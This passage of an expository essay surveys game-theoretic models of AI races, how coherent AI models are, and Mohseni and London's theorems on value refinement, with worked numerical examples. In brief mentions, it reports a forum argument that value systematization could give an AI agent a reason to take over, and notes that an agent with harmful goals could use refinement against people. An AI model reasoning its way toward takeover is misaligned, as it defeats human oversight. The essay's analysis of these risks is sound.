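If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 percent. Above it, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does too. An agreement is then possible, and the hard part is making sure the other side keeps it. But if leaders think winning is as good as losing control is bad, the limit is 50 percent. Roussel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about countries in a 2026 paper. As *The Selfish Moratorium* summarizes it, racing is not always the best strategy, and self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

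Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that AI governance is harder than nuclear arms control, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify. He draws a comparison with the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons.

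One of Dasdan's conditions for a tragedy is that each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. LaCroix and Mohseni's game doesn't meet this condition, because a player whose choice decides the outcome does better by cooperating, provided that r·m is greater than c. Their cautious optimism about small groups depends on this difference. It also makes their game similar to the stag hunt view of the race, since in both, people may cooperate if they expect enough others to do so.

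Mohseni does not seem to have written about AI races. His 2022 CV lists no papers, drafts or talks about them. His profile on GreaterWrong, a viewer for the online forum LessWrong, lists posts from early 2025 on trust, decision theory and why the human sciences are hard.

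## What does he say about rational agents and AI?

In his 2025 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Mohseni said that he uses game theory and decision theory to understand and predict the behavior of advanced AI systems. The leading models do not yet resemble the agents in those theories, because their "beliefs" and "values" are often incoherent, but he thinks this may change as they improve. That would raise the questions of which theory of rational action AI agents will converge on and which they should converge on. Answering them might let people forecast and guide AI behavior even after AI surpasses them in many areas.

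In decision theory, an agent is coherent if it chooses as though it had one set of probabilities and one scale of value. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is not coherent. If they will pay a cent for each swap to a drink they prefer, after three swaps they will have their original drink and three cents less.

Coherent agents can still disagree about what to do. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what is in the closed box, so taking only that box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause,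 and the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both is always $1,000 better. Two AI systems with the same goals and beliefs could therefore act differently. In the interview, Mohseni did not say which theory he favors.

### How coherent are AI models?

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart, as people do. The study examined the models' behavior and internal activity and found that some models often mix up the three. This makes it harder to say what such a model values, but it is not quite incoherence in the decision theorist's sense, because the model might still rank its options consistently.

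*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, looked at errors instead. It divides a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The average squared error equals bias squared plus variance, and the paper defines incoherence as the share that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an incoherence of 0, and one that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has an incoherence of 1, though both have an average squared error of 4.

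They tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

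A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues its goals coherently. A model that rarely makes errors would score close to 1 if those errors were all random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, one of the paper's researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for whether a model makes the same error each time, and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment.

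So the study doesn't really test Mohseni's claim. A model that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea on every attempt would get a perfect score. Testing the claim would mean checking whether a model's choices fit any single set of beliefs and values. Some odd answers may also not reflect beliefs at all. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) examines when it is right to call a model's behavior irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better. Social scientists have long had the same problem with unfamiliar cultures.

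Whether AI agents will become coherent is a separate question. In the online discussion *Agency is not a natural kind*, a participant complained that people in AI safety often assume agents will inevitably seek to become rational. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers will have to design or train AI agents to be consistent and unified in purpose. If Shea is right, the answer to Mohseni's first puzzle depends partly on what developers choose to train.

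*Value systematization*, another forum post, describes one way coherence could be dangerous. An agent might come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, which could give it a reason to take over. Mohseni's 2025 paper is about the opposite process, in which an agent draws finer distinctions among the things it values.

### Learning facts and learning values

He wrote the paper "Learning the Value of Value Learning" with his colleague Alex John London, who works on the ethics of medical research and AI. It appeared online in November 2025. In AI safety, "value learning" usually means a machine learning what people value. In the version that LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes, the machine considers many possible sets of values and weighs them by how likely they are. Mohseni and London instead use the term for an agent learning about its own values.

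They start from a classical result, best known from the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. For example, a walker faces a 50 percent chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, or 5 on average. Without a forecast, the walker does best to take the umbrella. With a free and perfect forecast, the walker gets 10 on dry days and 6 on wet ones, or 8 on average. A useless forecast would do no harm, because the walker could ignore it.

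This assumes that the walker already knows every option and how much each outcome is worth. Real people often don't know this, and may find out what they care about only when they think about a choice in detail. Mohseni and London wanted to know whether that kind of thinking is also worthwhile.

They use a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Other versions of decision theory separate acts, states of the world and outcomes, and fix the list of each in advance. Jeffrey and Bolker treated them all as propositions, statements that can be true or false, and gave each a probability and a utility. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If B₁ and B₂ are the two ways of doing A, then

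U(A) = P(B₁|A) × U(A and B₁) + P(B₂|A) × U(A and B₂).

Any proposition can always be divided by drawing a further distinction. Mohseni and London start with an agent who has considered only some of these distinctions. The agent refines an act by splitting it into two versions she had not previously told apart. In one example, an arborist who is thinking of splitting a resource with a baker realizes that she could give the baker either the rind or the fruit. An agent can also discover entirely new acts by refining a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of".

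### Why refinement pays

With invented numbers, suppose the arborist values splitting at 5 and her only alternative, walking away, at 4. She expects that careful thought will lead to one of two equally likely valuations:

| Outcome of reflection | Baker gets rind | Baker gets fruit | Walk away | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting looks better | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Splitting looks worse | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

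If she split without thinking, the baker would be equally likely to get either part. Splitting would then be worth 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, for an average of 5, which is the value she gives it now. If she thinks first, she can choose the best option in each case, for an expected value of 7.

Mohseni and London's theorem is that refining an act always raises expected utility if three conditions hold. First, the act must currently be one of the agent's best options. Second, her current valuation of it must equal what she expects her valuation to be after refinement, which Mohseni and London call the Refinement Reflection Principle. Third, she must be uncertain about how the refinement will turn out, with no chance that the two versions are worth exactly the same. They also assume that refinement is free and that the decision to refine is not itself evidence about anything.

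The proof compares three averages. The best option after refinement is worth at least as much as the better of the two versions, because the agent can still choose something else. The better version is worth more than the weighted average of both, unless they are equal, which has probability zero. The reflection principle implies that this weighted average is expected to equal the act's current value. In the example, the three averages are 7, 6.5 and 5.

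The gain has two sources. If the baker chose a part at random, the arborist could use what she learned only to reject a bad split. She would then expect 6, a gain of 1 that is just the classical value of information. The other gain of 1 comes from being able to choose between versions she had not told apart before. This kind of refinement is therefore most useful to agents with a lot of control over how they carry out their plans.

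Refinement can also resolve conflicts between values. Suppose telling a friend a painful truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while silence scores 2 and 6. If these are the only options, the choice depends on how much each value matters. But "telling" might be an average of telling the friend harshly, which scores 8 and −1, and telling them gently, which scores 8 and 7. The gentle version is at least as good as every alternative on both values, so the agent doesn't need to weigh one against the other. Mohseni and London prove that refinement has some chance of ending a dilemma this way if the agent's uncertainty includes the possibility that such an option exists. This assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so although the result shows how a dilemma can disappear, it doesn't establish how often that will happen.

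### Conflicts between two parties

Extra information can hurt a player in a game, because opponents may respond to it. Mohseni and London argue that refinement still helps, even in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random and have an expected payoff of 0. Now suppose the first player finds two ways of showing heads. Whatever her opponent does, one is worth 0.2 more to her than before and the other 0.2 less. She uses the better one, and her equilibrium payoff rises to 0.1. If that version is also worth 0.2 more to her opponent, his payoff rises to 0.1 too, and the game becomes positive-sum.

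According to the theorem, both players can expect to gain at the equilibrium with the highest joint payoff. In this game, though, only the player who refines can expect to gain. Her choice of version doesn't depend on its value to her opponent, so he is as likely to get −0.1 as 0.1. The game still has only one equilibrium, so the players cannot coordinate on a better one.

Mohseni and London note that the result fails if the players believe that any new option will also be zero-sum, as in chess or poker. They think such rigid conflict is less common in markets, diplomacy and evolution. Their theorems don't cover social dilemmas, where a new option can hurt everyone. For example, two partners who both work hard may be better off if neither notices that they could slack off undetected.

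Bargaining is a more natural setting for the idea. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of what two parties will agree on, maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose the baker values all of the rind at 8 and all of the fruit at 2, the arborist values the rind at 2 and the fruit at 8, and neither gets anything without a deal. If they can only divide the whole proportionally, each takes half and gets 5. Once they see that the parts are separable, the baker takes the rind, the arborist takes the fruit, and each gets 8. The gain from separating the parts increases as their preferences differ more.

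Mohseni and London claim that both parties can always expect to gain if there is some chance that they weigh the parts differently. They reason that a larger product of the two parties' payoffs benefits both, but the product can grow while one payoff shrinks. Suppose the arborist values all of the rind at 6 and all of the fruit at 4. The baker values all of the fruit at 5. He needs only a fifth of the rind, which is worth 5 to him, and has almost no use for more. If they divide the whole proportionally, the baker takes a fifth of everything and gets 6, while the arborist gets 8. If they bargain over each part separately, he takes a fifth of the rind and 60 percent of the fruit, so he gets 8 and she gets 6.4. The product rises from 48 to 51.2, but the arborist loses. If both expect values close to these, she can expect to lose, so the theorem needs a further condition. For example, neither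 party can lose if both value each part in proportion to how much of it they get and a failed negotiation is worth nothing to them.

### When reflection goes wrong

If every free refinement is an improvement, an agent might never stop thinking. Mohseni and London reply first by limiting the analysis to agents with a finite number of possible acts, so the refinements eventually run out. They also add a fixed cost for each refinement and assume that the gains shrink toward zero. The agent should then keep refining as long as the expected gain from the next refinement is at least its cost. If the gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and each refinement costs 0.4, the agent should refine three times, for a net gain of 2.3. The paper's formula has the agent stop one refinement too early. Mohseni and London don't explain how an agent should estimate the gains, which also takes thought, and they leave uncertain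 costs to future work.

Mohseni and London also argue that people routinely have expectations about distinctions they haven't yet thought of, though this may seem impossible. People expect to learn more from thinking about a new problem than a familiar one, they argue, so they must have a rough sense of what reflection is worth. That is plausible, but the theorem requires the agent's current valuation to exactly match the average of her possible future ones. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires this even for ordinary beliefs.

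The condition is most doubtful when someone else steers the reflection. A car dealer can encourage a buyer to think carefully about leather and cloth seats until leather seems worth 8, although on her own she would have valued it at 3. If she gives up an alternative worth 5 for it, she loses 2 by her own standards. The theorem doesn't apply to a buyer who expects to be manipulated, because she should not trust her future valuation. If she doesn't expect it, she will wrongly think the theorem applies. The guarantee is about what an agent expects, and the reliability of that expectation depends on the process that shapes her values.

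Even honest reflection can narrow what a person notices. *Value Collapse* (2022), a talk announcement from Cardiff University, suggests that overly clear values can close people's minds, because values direct attention. It criticizes explicit metrics such as grades and profits, whereas refinement adds distinctions instead of reducing everything to one number. But the worry applies to refinement too if an early distinction keeps an agent from looking for others. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that explicit representations of value don't contain everything an agent values. If so, an agent can't find out everything it cares about just by consulting its utility function.

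### "Refine, then maximize"

Mohseni and London conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". The usual arguments for coherence, like the one about the drinks, take an agent's utility function as given. But acting on it without further thought is also a choice, and sometimes a bad one. They compare this to the paradox of hedonism, in which people who pursue only pleasure get less of it than people who care about other things. Similarly, an agent that maximizes its current utility function may do worse, by its own standards, than one that treats the function as a hypothesis to revise.

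The paper is about agents in general. When Mohseni and London discuss the theorems' implications, they include AI systems, along with people, organizations and institutions, among the decision makers that may be unsure whether they understand their own values well enough. The theorems don't show that current AI models have values of this kind, or that an AI system that refined its values would move closer to human ones. An agent with harmful goals could also use refinement to pursue them more effectively.

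Mohseni does not seem to have published another paper on AI in 2026.

### Are preferences the right basis for alignment?

Some researchers think preferences and expected utility are the wrong foundation for AI alignment, partly because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people may both choose to keep a promise, one because she enjoys helping and the other because she thinks she must, though she would rather not. An AI system given only their choices could not predict when each would want to be released from the promise. The economist Amartya Sen criticized economics on similar grounds in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites Sen, calls for "thick" models of value, which would represent more than a ranking.

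Mohseni and London partly agree. They hold that the values underneath a utility function are what matter, and their result on dilemmas does not require a common scale for honesty and compassion. They also say that their results do not favor either side in the dispute over whether all values are comparable. But they still represent each value with numbers, and those numbers don't show why someone holds that value.

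Another objection is that even perfectly refined preferences don't determine how to treat people who disagree. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instead uses contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people could agree to, and adapts it to agents with limited time and computing power. The Nash solution is also a kind of agreement, but it rewards bargaining power. If two people divide ten units and both would get nothing without a deal, each gets five. If one of them would get four without a deal, that person gets seven and the other gets three, although nothing about fairness or need has changed.

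Decision theory can still be useful to someone who accepts both objections. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies it to deciding when to delegate a decision to an AI system with imperfect values. The objections apply mainly to Mohseni's second puzzle, about which theory AI agents should follow. Even if expected utility is a poor ideal for AI, developers may end up building agents that maximize it, and people would then need the theory to predict what those agents will do.
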